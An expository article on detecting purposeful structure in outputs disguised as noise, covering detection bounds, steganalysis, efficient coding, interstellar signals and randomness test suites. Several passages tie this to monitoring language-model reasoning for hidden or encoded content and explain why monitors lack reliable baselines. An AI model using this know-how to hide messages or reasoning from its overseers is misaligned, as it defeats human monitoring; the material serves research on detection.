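# Detecting purposeful structure in outputs made to look like noise

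## What an observer must decide, and what makes an observer weaker

Detecting purposeful structure means examining an output and deciding whether someone or something made it for a purpose that its appearance hides. The output may look like noise, as an encrypted file does to anyone without the password, or it may look ordinary. A holiday photograph, for example, can carry a page of text in its least significant bits with no visible change. Forensic analysts face this problem when they search images for hidden messages, as do astronomers looking for signals from other civilisations. People who oversee AI systems face it when they read a model's written reasoning and wonder whether the text serves a hidden purpose.

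The observer is whoever examines the output and must decide whether it has purposeful structure. The hard cases are those in which the observer is weaker than the sender or the intended receiver, meaning that the observer knows less about the code or has less computing power or data.

### A test between two hypotheses

Statisticians treat this kind of decision as a choice between two hypotheses. Under the first, the output came from the null model, the probability distribution that outputs follow when nothing is hidden in them. Under the second, the output serves a purpose and follows some other distribution. In *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012), Alice may be sending Bob a faint radio signal, and a warden named Willie listens and must decide whether he is hearing only static or static plus Alice's signal.

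Willie can accuse Alice when she is silent, which is a false positive, or fail to notice her when she is transmitting, which is a miss. These errors have probabilities α and β, respectively. Any procedure that takes an output and guesses whether it came from the null model is a distinguisher. One that flags every output never misses, but its false-positive rate is 1, so α + β = 1. One that ignores the output and tosses a coin also has α + β = 1. A distinguisher is useful only if it brings this sum below 1. Its advantage is 1 − (α + β), which is the probability that it flags a designed output minus the probability that it flags a null one.

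The largest advantage any distinguisher can have is the total variation distance, V, between the two distributions. To compute V, add up the absolute differences between the probabilities that the two distributions give to each possible output, then halve the total. The best possible test has α + β = 1 − V. Suppose the null model is a fair coin and the alternative is a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. The probabilities differ by 0.1 for heads and 0.1 for tails, so V is 0.1. An observer who sees a single toss can do no better than flag heads, which gives 50% false positives and 40% misses, a sum of 0.9.

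For long outputs V is awkward, because the sum runs over every possible sequence. Proofs in this area therefore usually go through another measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p₀ ln(p₀ / p₁)

Here p₀ and p₁ are the probabilities that the null model and the alternative give to an output, and the sum runs over all outputs. D is zero only when the two distributions coincide. It has one property that V lacks: for independent samples it simply adds up, so that n samples have n times the divergence of one. A standard result called Pinsker's inequality says that V is at most √(D/2), and it follows that

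α + β ≥ 1 − √(D/2)

If D is 0.02, then √(D/2) is 0.1 and the two error rates sum to at least 0.9 for any test. A detector held to 5% false positives would miss at least 85% of the designed outputs. The coin that lands heads 60% of the time has almost the same divergence from a fair coin, 0.0204.

The bound sets a minimum on the observer's errors, which favours the sender. Bash and colleagues assume that Willie knows both distributions exactly. A real observer seldom knows the second one, and so can only do worse. A large D also does not guarantee that any particular observer will succeed.

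Repetition does help the observer. Over 100 tosses, the coin's divergence grows to about 2.04, and the bound becomes uninformative because its right-hand side falls below zero. *On f-Divergences* (2018) compares this bound with the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, which is tighter once D passes 1.594 and gives a floor of about 0.07 for the 100 tosses. The observer's actual error is well above that floor. Flagging any run with 55 or more heads gives about 18% false positives and 13% misses, which add up to about 0.31. That is still much lower than 0.9, and the improvement came only from watching the same coin for longer.

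### Entropy and redundancy

Two more quantities, entropy and redundancy, describe how much room an output leaves for such tests. The Shannon entropy of a source, H = −Σ p log₂ p, is the average number of bits per symbol that the most efficient code needs. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss, and the 60% coin has about 0.97. Redundancy is the part of a message that could be removed without losing information, usually given as the percentage by which the entropy falls short of its maximum.

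English is highly redundant. Its 27 symbols, the letters and the space, could carry about 4.8 bits each. Claude Shannon's *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) put the entropy at roughly 2.3 bits per letter when the statistics span at most eight letters, and at about 1 bit when they span a hundred. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (Zhong, Sivan and colleagues, 2026) reports that measurements with large language models also give about 1 bit per letter, which makes English around 80% redundant.

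When the null model is uniform noise, the divergence of a source from that noise equals the source's redundancy, which is the maximum entropy minus the actual entropy. (This is D with the two distributions swapped, and Pinsker's inequality holds in that order too.) A test against noise can therefore detect a source only through its redundancy, which a sender removes by compressing the message to the limit.

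### Looking like noise and looking natural

Uniform noise is the one null model that an observer can know perfectly, because every string of a given length has the same probability. If the output imitates something natural, such as a photograph or a paragraph, the null model is a cover distribution. Nobody can write that distribution down, so the observer has to approximate it from examples.

A disguise that works against one null model can fail against the other. *Detecting Steganographic Content on the Internet* (Provos and Honeyman, 2001) explains how encrypted data hidden in an image can be detected. Encrypted data has equal numbers of ones and zeros, but the stored values of a real image are not evenly spread. Suppose the value 2 is more common than the value 3. Overwriting the lowest bit of each value with encrypted bits turns more 2s into 3s than 3s into 2s, so the two counts become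 more equal. A test that looks for suspiciously even pairs will find the message because its bits resemble perfect noise. Conversely, a friendly letter that goes unnoticed in a mailbag would be obvious in a file of random bits.

### Three ways of being weaker

*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why one reader may be able to use information in a message that another cannot: keys, prior knowledge and computing resources. A similar division is useful here because a remedy for one weakness may not help with another.

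A key is secret information that makes hidden structure easy to read or verify. Suppose that a sender picks half of all possible strings at random, tells the receiver which half, and then sends only strings from it. The receiver can check ten outputs and be nearly certain, because pure noise would land in the chosen half ten times in a row only once in 1,024 attempts. To an observer without the key, the strings look uniformly random. The only clue is that repeats turn up twice as often when the pool is half the size, and repeats are very rare until the sample is large. *Testing Distribution Identity Efficiently* (2009) cites the known result that, with n possible strings, the observer needs on the order of √n samples. For strings of 128 bits that is about 18 billion billion, compared with ten for an observer who has the key.

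A random half of all 128-bit strings is too large to write down, so a practical sender would use a short key and a public rule that generates the half from it. An observer who knows the rule can then try every key, limited only by computing power. This is feasible for some short keys. JSteg-Shell, a program for hiding data in images, used keys that amounted to only 35 bits, and Provos and Honeyman estimated that one desktop computer of 2001 could try them all within four days. Each further bit doubles the work, and at 128 bits the search is hopeless even though the evidence is in the output. The divergence bound doesn't account for this difficulty because it describes what an observer with unlimited computing power could do, so D can be enormous while every feasible test fails. More samples are little help to an observer who lacks computing power; faster machines or a mathematical shortcut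 are needed.

The remaining weakness is a shortage of data, either too few outputs to test or too little knowledge of what innocent outputs look like. *Quantum Closeness Testing* (2019) collects results that quantify the effect of the second shortage. To check a source against a fully known null model with d possible outputs, an observer needs on the order of √d/ε² samples, where ε is the smallest difference the observer wants to detect. An observer who must also learn the null model from samples needs on the order of the larger of √d/ε² and d^(2/3)/ε^(4/3). With a trillion possible outputs, and ignoring ε and constant factors, the requirement rises from about a million samples to about a hundred million.

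Even for English, the best-studied null model, the estimate depends on how much text the observer reads. In *Large language models and the entropy of English*, Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025) found that in web text and Wikipedia articles, the next character keeps getting easier to predict as the preceding context grows to around 10,000 characters. An observer who reads one paragraph at a time therefore has a less accurate model of normal text than one who reads the whole chapter.

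Image detectors usually fail for a simpler reason. Researchers train them on carefully prepared databases, and *Blind Data Adaptation to tackle Covariate Shift in Operational Steganalysis* (2024) describes how they then fail on real-world pictures from unknown sources, a problem called cover-source mismatch.

Anwar and colleagues argue that collecting a larger and more representative set of innocent material is a circular remedy for the written reasoning of language models. To assemble the set, somebody must first determine which reasoning is innocent, which is what the set was meant to help determine. Borrowing the set from a model that nobody suspects does not obviously help either, because normal reasoning differs considerably between models.

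### Structure, design and meaning

An observer who rejects the null model has learned only that the output contains structure the model does not account for. The rejection does not show whether anyone designed that structure or what it means.

The two-hypothesis set-up tends to hide the difference between unusual structure and purposeful structure, because it offers only two distributions. In practice, there is usually some undirected process that the observer has not modelled. The detector that Provos and Honeyman built tended to flag paintings with plain, single-coloured backgrounds. Those images were unusual by the detector's standards, but their structure came from the painting. Anwar and colleagues give a less settled case, a passage of strangely worded reasoning from OpenAI's model o3. It might be an attempt at encoded reasoning or a harmless by-product of training, and its odd wording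 does not show which. They also point out that text with hidden content can look entirely normal.

Sometimes the setting lets an observer infer design from structure alone. In Willie's case the only alternative to static is Alice, so once he finds structure he can shut the channel down without understanding the message. Reading the message usually establishes both structure and design. If a candidate password turns the low bits of a photograph into the first section of *The Hunting of the Snark*, chance is no longer a serious explanation. An observer who can't read a message can conclude very little from that, since they may just lack the key.

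### When hidden messages are rare

When hidden content is rare, even an excellent detector can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose that 1 output in 10,000 hides something, and that a detector catches 95% of these while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. In a million outputs, it flags 95 of the 100 that hide something and 9,999 of the other 999,900. Only about 1 in 106 of its 10,094 alarms is correct, even though its advantage is 0.94, close to the maximum.

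Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this point about software that watches computer networks for break-ins, and concluded that the false-alarm rate is what limits such systems. The same is true in the example above, where raising detection from 95% to 100% only increases the chance that an alarm is genuine to 1 in 101, whereas cutting false positives from 1% to 0.01% makes almost half of the alarms genuine. Running a second test of the same quality on the flagged outputs would help about as much if its mistakes were independent of the first test's. That independence is hard to achieve, because a painting with a flat background may well fool both tests.

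Provos and Honeyman ran into this problem after press reports that terrorists were hiding messages in images on auction sites. They ran their detector on two million pictures from eBay, and it flagged about 17,000. When they had calibrated it on some 1,500 photographs from a digital camera, it had produced no false positives, though at the eBay rate it would have flagged about 13. The eBay pictures were often of much lower quality, and a null model built on good photographs did not fit them.

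To check whether any of the alarms were real, Provos and Honeyman used a cluster of 60 computers to guess passwords for the 15,000 images that seemed to contain data hidden by the program JPHide. The cluster cracked the test images they had planted but found no real messages. The search would have missed a careful sender with a strong password, as well as anyone using the latest version of the program OutGuess, which their tests could not detect. They still thought it most likely that hardly anyone was hiding messages online, because among many users some would have picked a weak password or a detectable program, and the search should have caught a few of them.

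## Why an efficient message looks random without its code

A sender can produce output that resembles noise without meaning to hide anything. Sending each symbol takes time and energy, so an efficient sender leaves out whatever the receiver could work out without it. This also removes the patterns an outsider would use to spot a message, because a pattern is anything that lets someone predict one part of the message from another.

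### Shannon's limit on compression

Claude Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) established how far messages can be compressed. If a source has an entropy of H bits per symbol, a sender can encode long messages in as close to H binary digits per symbol as desired. No code that lets the receiver recover the messages can use fewer than H on average.

If a source emits the letters A, B, C and D independently, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, its entropy is 1.75 bits per letter. There are 2²⁰⁰ possible strings of 100 letters, but in a long string each letter almost certainly appears in about its expected proportion. Only about 2¹⁷⁵ strings have those proportions, and they are all roughly equally likely. The sender can number these strings and transmit the number, which takes about 175 binary digits instead of 200. The rare remaining strings can have a longer code.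 Since the numbers come up about equally often, their digits show little pattern.

For this particular source, Shannon also gave a code that reaches the limit exactly and needs no list:

| Letter | Probability | Codeword | Digits × probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 1/4 | 10 | 0.5 |
| C | 1/8 | 110 | 0.375 |
| D | 1/8 | 111 | 0.375 |

The last column adds up to 1.75, the same as the entropy. No codeword is the beginning of another, so the receiver can split the stream without separators, and 0100 can only be decoded as ABA.

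The output has exactly the same distribution as a run of fair coin flips. The first digit of a codeword is 0 if the letter is A, which happens half the time. If the digit is 1, the letter must be B, C or D. B has half of the remaining probability, so the second digit is also 0 half the time. If that digit is 1 too, C and D are equally likely, so the third digit is again 0 half the time. Every digit is therefore a fair flip regardless of the digits before it, and no distinguisher has any advantage. If the sender had used the plain code 00, 01, 10, 11, about 69% of the digits would have been zeros, and an observer could have noticed the excess by counting the zeros in a hundred digits.

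At this limit, even knowing the code does not help anyone tell a message from noise. If the receiver decodes coin tosses, the result is half As, a quarter Bs and an eighth each of Cs and Ds, just as the real source would produce. Shannon similarly remarked that if language had no redundancy, any sequence of letters would be a reasonable text and any grid of letters a crossword. Everyday compression programs are far from this limit, and random digits fed into their decoders produce gibberish or an error.

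The code for the four-letter source matches the entropy exactly. *An operational characterization of the notion of probability by algorithmic randomness* (2016) explains that a code of this kind does so only when each symbol's probability is 2⁻ᴸ, where L is the length of its codeword. A coin that lands heads 60% of the time doesn't meet this condition. Coding one toss at a time takes a full binary digit per toss, although the entropy is only 0.971 bits per toss. The best code for groups of three tosses averages 0.981 digits per toss. Longer groups come closer, but the sender must wait for a whole group before encoding it, and Shannon noted that nearly ideal coding generally requires a long delay at both ends.

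### How close compressed data comes to noise

Many researchers believed that any sufficiently compressed data approaches uniform noise, a conjecture information theorists call the folklore of source coding. Hayashi (2016), in *Finite-Block-Length Analysis in Classical and Quantum Information Theory*, explains that whether the conjecture holds depends on how one measures closeness. Te Sun Han proved it for the Kullback–Leibler divergence divided by message length. It fails for the total variation distance V, which determines how much better than guessing the best possible test can tell compressed data from uniform noise.

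Hayashi showed in *Second order asymptotics in fixed-length source coding and intrinsic randomness* that when a code's outputs all have the same length, the probability of a decoding failure and the output's distance V from uniform noise add up to at least about 1 for long messages. So if a fixed-length code almost always decodes correctly, a fully informed observer can almost always distinguish its output from uniform noise.

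The four-letter source shows how both results can hold. A message of 10,000 letters carries 17,500 bits on average, with a standard deviation of about 83 bits, so a fixed-length code that fails on only 1% of messages needs about 17,693 digits. The extra 193 digits are about 1% of the total, and that share shrinks towards zero as messages get longer, which is why Han's measure shows no problem. But 193 extra digits allow 2¹⁹³ times as many outputs as the source commonly uses, so V is about 0.99.

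To exploit this, an observer has to know which outputs are common. That would be obvious if the sender numbered the messages from most to least probable, because a typical output would begin with around 200 zeros. If the sender assigned the numbers at random, an outsider would find it as hard as in the earlier example of a secret half of all strings. The variable-length code in the table avoids the problem, but the length of its output depends on the message, so an observer who can see where messages begin and end learns something about them.

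### Black-body radiation as an efficient signal

The same reasoning applies to physical signals. Shannon considered a radio channel of bandwidth W, with thermal noise of power N and a transmitter of average power P, and showed that it can carry at most

C = W log₂(1 + P/N)

bits per second. To approach this rate, the transmitted signal must itself resemble white noise, which has the highest entropy of any signal of the same power. In his scheme the sender and receiver share a list of noise samples, one for each message, and the receiver picks the sample closest to what arrives. Anyone without the list hears only a louder hiss.

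In *The physical limits of communication*, Lachmann, Newman and Moore (2004) asked what the best signal looks like if a sender can use any electromagnetic radiation and is limited only by energy. Their argument, first circulated as a preprint in 1999, starts with a closed tube whose walls reflect perfectly. Each possible state of the radiation inside stands for one message, and the sender hands the tube to the receiver.

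With no limit on energy, the sender would convey the most information by using all the states equally often. With a fixed average energy, higher-energy states must be rarer. The distribution with the highest entropy then gives a state of energy E a probability proportional to e^(−E/T), where T sets how quickly the probability falls as energy rises. Radiation in thermal equilibrium follows the same distribution, because Shannon's formula for information is identical to the formula for thermodynamic entropy, which physicists maximize under the same constraint. T is then the temperature, in units of energy.

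It follows that each mode of the radiation, meaning each independent way in which it can vibrate, holds on average 1/(e^(ε/T) − 1) photons of energy ε. The number of modes that point towards a given receiver grows as ε², and each photon contributes energy ε. Multiplying these together gives the energy at each ε:

I(ε) ∝ ε³ / (e^(ε/T) − 1)

This is the black-body spectrum, the glow of an ideal object that absorbs all the light falling on it.

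To turn the tube into a transmitter, the sender removes one end and lets the light escape towards the receiver. The light carries everything needed to reconstruct the original state. No other beam from a source of that size could carry more information for the same energy. If one did, running it backwards in time would trap it in the tube and produce a set of states with more than the maximum entropy, a contradiction.

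The temperature depends on the power P, the distance d, and the areas of the transmitter and receiver, Aₜ and Aᵣ:

T⁴ ∝ P d² / (Aₜ Aᵣ)

Doubling the power raises the temperature by 19% and the information rate by 68%. For one watt sent between two one-square-metre antennas a metre apart, the temperature is about 86 kelvin and the maximum information rate is 1.61 × 10²¹ bits per second.

Lachmann and colleagues argue that searching for patterns within particular frequency bands wouldn't help an outsider, since any regularity would mean the sender could have packed in more information. They describe the whole argument as a thought experiment, which gives an upper limit on efficiency but no method of reaching it.

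They also identify a large exception. The argument assumes that the receiver measures where across the beam each photon arrives, or in which direction it is travelling. Most receivers can't do this, and record only energy, timing and perhaps polarization. The number of usable modes then no longer grows with ε², and the best spectrum becomes

I(ε) ∝ ε / (e^(ε/T) − 1)

which is the form a black body would have in a one-dimensional world. The 1999 preprint notes that it is easy to distinguish from the ordinary kind. The two differ most at low photon energies, where halving ε cuts the output of an ordinary black body to about a quarter but leaves the one-dimensional spectrum almost level. With one watt, such a signal can carry at most 2.03 × 10¹⁷ bits per second, about 8,000 times less than before, and its temperature is about a million kelvin.

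The exception also covers any broadcast to receivers whose location the sender doesn't know. Only a beam aimed at a known receiver capable of these difficult measurements would have an ordinary black-body spectrum.

### Whether a black body would blend in

Hippke and Forgan (2017), in *Interstellar communication. III. Optimal frequency to maximize data rate*, accept the result for an observer who lacks the code, provided nothing between the stars absorbs the light. But they argue that such a signal would not pass for a natural source, because almost no known astronomical object is a perfect black body. Elements in a star's atmosphere, for example, absorb particular wavelengths and leave dark lines in its spectrum.

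Hippke and Forgan's main evidence comes from *Black-Body Stars* (2017), in which Suzuki and Fukugita fitted black-body curves to the spectra of 798,593 star-like objects. They found 465 close matches and rejected all but 22 after looking for absorption lines by eye. One of these failed a check in ultraviolet light and four gave off too much infrared, which left 17. Hippke and Forgan suggested that any of the 17 that still showed no lines under closer study should be a prime target in the search for artificial signals.

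Suzuki and Fukugita had suggested that the objects were white dwarfs, the dense remnants of dead stars, with helium atmospheres too cool to produce visible lines. Serenelli, Rohrmann and Fukugita (2018), in *On the nature of black body stars*, modelled such atmospheres and found that helium with a trace of hydrogen, one atom for every 250,000 to one million of helium, reproduces the observed colours very well. Hippke (2019), in *Interstellar communication network. I. Overview and assumptions*, lists such white dwarfs among the natural exceptions, along with the cosmic microwave background and the radiation expected from black holes. The rarity of black-body signals makes them easier to pick out for further study, but it is weak evidence that anyone made them.

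Absorption is a more damaging objection, because it changes which signal is efficient. Hydrogen between the stars blocks almost all light between about 50 and 91.2 nanometres, even from the nearest stars. An efficient sender would put no photons there, so the signal's spectrum would have a gap with sharp edges where a natural source's spectrum fades gradually. Hippke and Forgan also calculate that the best wavelength for a long-distance link is around 1 nanometre, in the X-ray range. A black body radiating mainly at that wavelength would be at about 3 million kelvin, hotter than the surface of any star.

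They doubt that a sender would gain much from spreading the signal over a whole black-body spectrum. They estimate that a narrow-band laser that also encodes data in the timing of its pulses can offer about 10¹⁰ distinguishable slots. The wider spectrum becomes worthwhile only when the receiver collects far more than 10¹⁰ photons per unit of time, and a source that bright would be prominent in the sky.

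The best spectrum also depends on geometry. According to Hippke, it is the one-dimensional black body only when the receiver intercepts all the transmitted power through a single spatial mode. For a small transmitter so far away that the receiver sees it as a point, the best spectrum instead rises steadily up to the highest frequency the equipment can handle, with a lower cut-off at about a tenth of that frequency.

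Making a signal more efficient moves it towards the highest-entropy distribution that its channel allows. The signal is hard to notice only if natural processes produce the same distribution. They do in the idealised tube, but generally not over interstellar distances.

### What efficiency does not hide

Even a signal without any internal pattern takes energy to send. According to Shannon's formula, a noise-like radio signal as strong as the background can carry up to one bit per second for each hertz of bandwidth, but the signal also doubles the total power that arrives. An observer who knows the usual background level needs only a power meter to detect the increase.

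Energy can also help identify a source with a featureless spectrum, if the observer knows its distance. Brightness, distance and temperature give the size of the emitting surface. Serenelli and colleagues had distances from the Gaia space telescope for 16 of the 17 stars. The resulting sizes implied an average mass of 0.606 times that of the Sun, which is typical of white dwarfs, and there is no particular reason to expect that figure from a transmitter.

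Location and movement are equally hard to disguise. Some distant galaxies have bright cores whose spectra are also featureless. Suzuki and Fukugita ruled these out by checking that their candidates moved measurably across the sky, as only nearby objects do.

The timing of transmissions can reveal a message whose digits look random. Lachmann and colleagues assume a stream of constant average intensity, so a sender who wants to match their result must keep transmitting even when there is nothing to report. Suppose instead that a sender uses the four-letter code, transmits each codeword as soon as its letter occurs, and then pauses. The digits are still fair coin flips when run together, but they now arrive in bursts. An observer would soon learn most of the code by seeing that every one-digit burst is 0 and every two-digit burst is 10.

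### Error correction puts redundancy back

Compression also makes a message fragile. In the four-letter code, ABA is 0100, and if noise flips the first digit, the receiver gets 1100, which decodes as CA. Senders on noisy channels therefore add redundancy back in a form the receiver can use to correct errors.

Shannon illustrates this with a code found by a method of Richard Hamming's. It sends four message digits in a block of seven, in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7, and uses the other three positions for checks. The sender chooses

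- digit 4 so that positions 4, 5, 6 and 7 contain an even number of ones
- digit 2 so that positions 2, 3, 6 and 7 do
- digit 1 so that positions 1, 3, 5 and 7 do.

The receiver recounts the three groups in that order, writing 1 for an odd count and 0 for an even one. These digits form a binary number that gives the position of the wrong digit, or zero if there is none.

These checks are patterns, though simple tests miss them. If the message digits are fair coin flips, zeros and ones remain equally common, and any three digits in a block still behave like independent flips. Only certain groups of four digits reveal the code, because they always contain an even number of ones. In noise, they would do so half the time. An observer who suspects blocks of seven can test all 127 possible groups of positions at each of the seven possible starting points, a total of 889 tests. Noise would pass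 a given test for 30 blocks in a row only about once in a billion attempts, so a little over 200 digits are enough to expose the code.

Noise can hide a code that is easy to find in the transmitted signal. In Shannon's example, the noise either leaves a block of seven digits unchanged or flips exactly one of them, with all eight outcomes equally likely. Together, the 16 possible blocks and eight outcomes produce each of the 128 seven-digit strings in exactly one way, so the received digits are again indistinguishable from fair coin flips. An observer could easily find the code from the transmitted digits but could not find it at all from the received ones, even though the receiver recovers every message.

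Shannon called this example somewhat unrealistic because the code matches the noise exactly. On a cleaner channel, where one block in ten contains an error, 90% of the received blocks would pass all three checks, compared with 12.5% of random blocks. According to Hayashi, no code constructed so far attains the optimal rate, so practical codes carry more redundancy than the noise requires. An observer may be able to detect this redundancy unless the sender used a code designed to look random without a key.

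### Senders below the limit

Senders often have good reasons to compress their messages far less than they could. Shannon pointed out that telegraph companies did not compress English, though doing so would have saved about half their transmission time. The redundancy they left in let a clerk reconstruct a message from context even when a sizable fraction of its letters arrived wrong.

A sender who does try to compress fully needs an accurate model of the source. If the four letters in the table were equally common, the same code would use 2.25 digits per letter, and two thirds of the digits would be ones. A model of English would have to be extremely good because the language has very long-range patterns. Compressed files also usually begin with a fixed header that identifies the format, so that the receiving program can use the right decoder.

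Shannon's theorem and the black-body argument therefore support only the claim that if a sender operates at the limit of efficiency, an outsider will find no pattern within the message. They don't show that an advanced sender would operate at that limit. A sender who wanted strangers to notice, such as the builder of an interstellar beacon, has reason to send a less efficient signal with a recognizable pattern.

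A random appearance does not show that a signal is efficient or that it carries a message. Shannon mentions a machine that calculates the digits of π. A sender could treat the digits as a random sequence and build a channel to carry them, but their entropy is zero, because a second machine at the other end could compute the same digits without any transmission.

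## Tests for randomness and what they can certify

An observer who wants to know whether a string of digits is noise can run statistical tests on it. Statisticians wrote most of these tests to check the random number generators used in simulations, lotteries and encryption. Their null model is a series of independent fair coin flips, so they also suit an observer who suspects that apparent noise contains a message.

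### How a test battery works

A test reduces the string to a single number and compares it with the values that noise would give. The frequency test simply counts the ones. A million fair coin flips give 500,000 ones on average, with a standard deviation of √(1,000,000 × ½ × ½) = 500. If a file has 501,500 ones, then

z = (501,500 − 500,000) / 500 = 3

The p-value is the probability that noise would land at least this far from the average in either direction. For z = 3 it is 0.0027, or about 1 in 370. It is not the probability that the file is noise, which also depends on the base rates discussed earlier. The best-known set of tests, from *A Statistical Test Suite for Random and Pseudorandom Number Generators* (Rukhin, Soto and colleagues, 2010), rejects a file when the p-value is below 0.01. This file therefore fails, although its excess of ones is only 0.15 percentage points.

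A file can pass the frequency test and still have an obvious pattern. Fourmilab's *HotBits Pseudorandom Generator* gives the example of 010101…, which has exactly the right number of ones. Observers therefore run a battery of tests that are sensitive to different departures from noise. Rukhin and colleagues wrote theirs for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and NIST's *Guide to the Statistical Tests* explains the purpose of all fifteen. They fall into roughly seven groups:

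| Departure from noise | NIST tests | A string that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | Frequency; frequency within a block | One with too many ones, overall or in places |
| Runs | Runs; longest run of ones | 010101…, which switches too often |
| Repeated patterns | Two template tests; serial; approximate entropy | One in which some short patterns are too common |
| Spectral peaks | Discrete Fourier transform | One with a faint rhythm, such as extra ones at every fiftieth place |
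| Linear dependence | Matrix rank; linear complexity | One in which each digit is the sum, modulo 2, of two earlier digits |
| Compressibility | Maurer's "universal statistical" test | One that keeps copying earlier passages |
| Drift | Cumulative sums; two random excursions tests | One whose running surplus of ones strays too far from zero |

The seven-digit error-correcting code described earlier would pass the frequency test, but seven zeros in a row begin at about 1 position in 39 in its output, compared with 1 in 128 for noise. The serial test counts every overlapping pattern of a chosen length, so it would detect the code if that length were seven or more.

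A string can also be too even to be noise. Wartel and Hill (2026), in *Assessing the Stochastic Properties of Modern Pseudo-Random Generators for Parallel Computing*, describe a generator with 32 bits of internal state that outputs 32 bits at a time. It can't repeat a value until it has gone through all 4.3 billion possible values. Half a million values from a noise source would contain about 29 repeats, so finding none is strong evidence against noise.

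Larger test batteries find smaller departures from randomness. L'Ecuyer and Simard's *TestU01* introduced a software library with three batteries of increasing severity, called SmallCrush, Crush and BigCrush. BigCrush reads nearly nine trillion bits and takes a few hours to run. Wartel and Hill still consider it the hardest battery for generators to pass.

### Failures that happen by chance

Noise fails any single test at the 1% level once in a hundred attempts. With fifteen independent tests, it would fail at least one 14% of the time. The real number is much larger. *Refracted Light Interaction in Turbulent Bubbling Water (RLITBW)* (2026), which applies the NIST suite to a new physical source of random bits, notes that one of the template tests alone has 148 sub-tests. If these were independent, noise would fail at least one 77% of the time. An observer who runs every test and reports only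 the worst result will find "structure" in most files of noise.

Wartel and Hill ran BigCrush on more than a thousand streams from each of six widely used generators, which took over four and a half years of computing time. About 68% to 73% of the runs passed every test. They concluded that the generators do not deserve their reputation for passing BigCrush, and advised users with parallel applications to pick streams that had passed.

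Their own arithmetic supports a milder conclusion, that most of the failures may have been due to chance. They counted a test as failed if its p-value was below 0.001 or above 0.999, and BigCrush produces about 160 p-values. If these are independent, an ideal source will pass every test only 72.6% of the time. The six generators have quite different designs, yet all had pass rates close to this figure, and the small shortfall may only mean that BigCrush produces more than 160 p-values. No failure had a p-value as extreme as 10⁻¹⁵. If most of the failures were due to chance, choosing only the streams that passed does not make a generator any better.

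L'Ecuyer and Simard repeat a test on fresh output when the result looks suspicious. One generator gave a p-value of 0.000073 on a test based on random walks. Five repeats gave 0.66, 0.86, 0.34, 0.10 and 0.22, so they attributed the first result to chance. When a generator has a real flaw, the p-value usually moves towards 0 or 1 exponentially fast as the sample grows.

Someone who has intercepted a single message cannot get more of it, but can instead divide the 0.01 threshold by the number of tests. This keeps the overall false-positive rate at or below 1% even if the tests overlap. With 160 tests, the threshold falls to about 0.00006. The file with 501,500 ones would then pass, and a file of the same length would need about 502,000 ones to fail. Each test added to a battery therefore makes the others slightly less sensitive.

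### What a pass is worth

Rukhin and colleagues warned that no set of statistical tests can certify a generator for a particular use, and that testing cannot replace cryptanalysis, the attempt to break the generator by studying its design. In April 2022 NIST (2022) decided to revise their document, partly to reject its use for assessing cryptographic generators. The revision has not appeared. In May 2026 NIST's *Crypto Publication Review Project* still listed the 2022 decision as the latest step, and NIST still offers the 2010 text for download, with software last corrected in 2014. Riesinger and Fuß (2025), in *Testing the Tests*, found imprecise probability constants and wrong worked examples in the text, and bugs in the software.

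The suite is still popular, and the review *Quantum Random Number Generators* (2026) calls it the most used. The cryptography company PQShield (2022) complained that people present results from such suites as the sole evidence that a generator is fit for cryptography. But a pass may require little. The bubbling-water source's developers tested ten sequences of a million bits each, and for most tests only about eight of the ten had to pass. A source that failed a given test 10% of the time, ten times as often as noise, would still meet that standard in 93% of trials.

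NIST plans to put more emphasis on stochastic models, which describe mathematically how a physical source produces its bits. Confidence then comes partly from knowledge of the device, which an observer who has only the output lacks.

### Compression as a test

Each test in a battery checks for a departure from randomness that somebody thought of in advance. Compression is more general, because any pattern that makes the file shorter counts as one.

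The observer first fixes a prefix-free code, in which no codeword is the beginning of another, as in the earlier four-letter example. If fair coin flips produce an endless string of digits, the chance that the string begins with a particular codeword of L digits is 2⁻ᴸ. The string can begin with at most one codeword, so the chances for all the codewords add up to at most 1.

Consider the files of n bits that the code shortens by at least k bits. Each has a codeword of at most n − k digits, which takes up at least 2^−(n−k) of that total, so there can be no more than 2^(n−k) such files. Noise produces all 2ⁿ files equally often, and therefore

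P(saving of k bits or more) ≤ 2^(n−k) / 2ⁿ = 2⁻ᵏ

Noise will shrink by 20 bits less than once in a million attempts, whatever the length of the file.

A simple code for million-bit files records the number of ones in 20 bits, then the file's position in a list of all files with that number of ones. A file with 505,000 ones takes 999,938 bits, a saving of 62. The probability that a random file would save that much is at most 2⁻⁶², or about one in five billion billion. A file with 501,500 ones takes 1,000,004 bits, slightly more than the original. This code is less sensitive than the frequency test because it uses bits to describe the bias.

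The bound holds only if the observer chooses the code before seeing the file. Otherwise, the observer could invent a code that gives this file a one-bit codeword. Someone who tries 1,000 compression programs and keeps the best result should add 10 bits to the compressed length to identify the program used. This is the same correction as dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests.

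Compressing a file to fewer than its original n bits is evidence only against uniform noise. Compression programs shrink almost any English text, whether or not it contains a hidden message. To test against another null model, the observer compares the compressed length with −log₂ P(x) instead of n, where P(x) is the probability of the file x under that model.

### Kolmogorov complexity and the universal test

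The most general code allows any computer program as a description. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and then stops. Changing the programming language changes K(x) by at most a constant that does not depend on x, because a program can include an interpreter for another language.

For a string x of n bits, *Algorithmic information theory and martingales* (2009) defines the randomness deficiency as n − K(x), the number of bits that the shortest description would save. A string of a million zeros has a deficiency of nearly a million. If no program is a prefix of another, the compression bound applies to these programs too, so at most one n-bit string in 2ᵏ has a deficiency of k or more.

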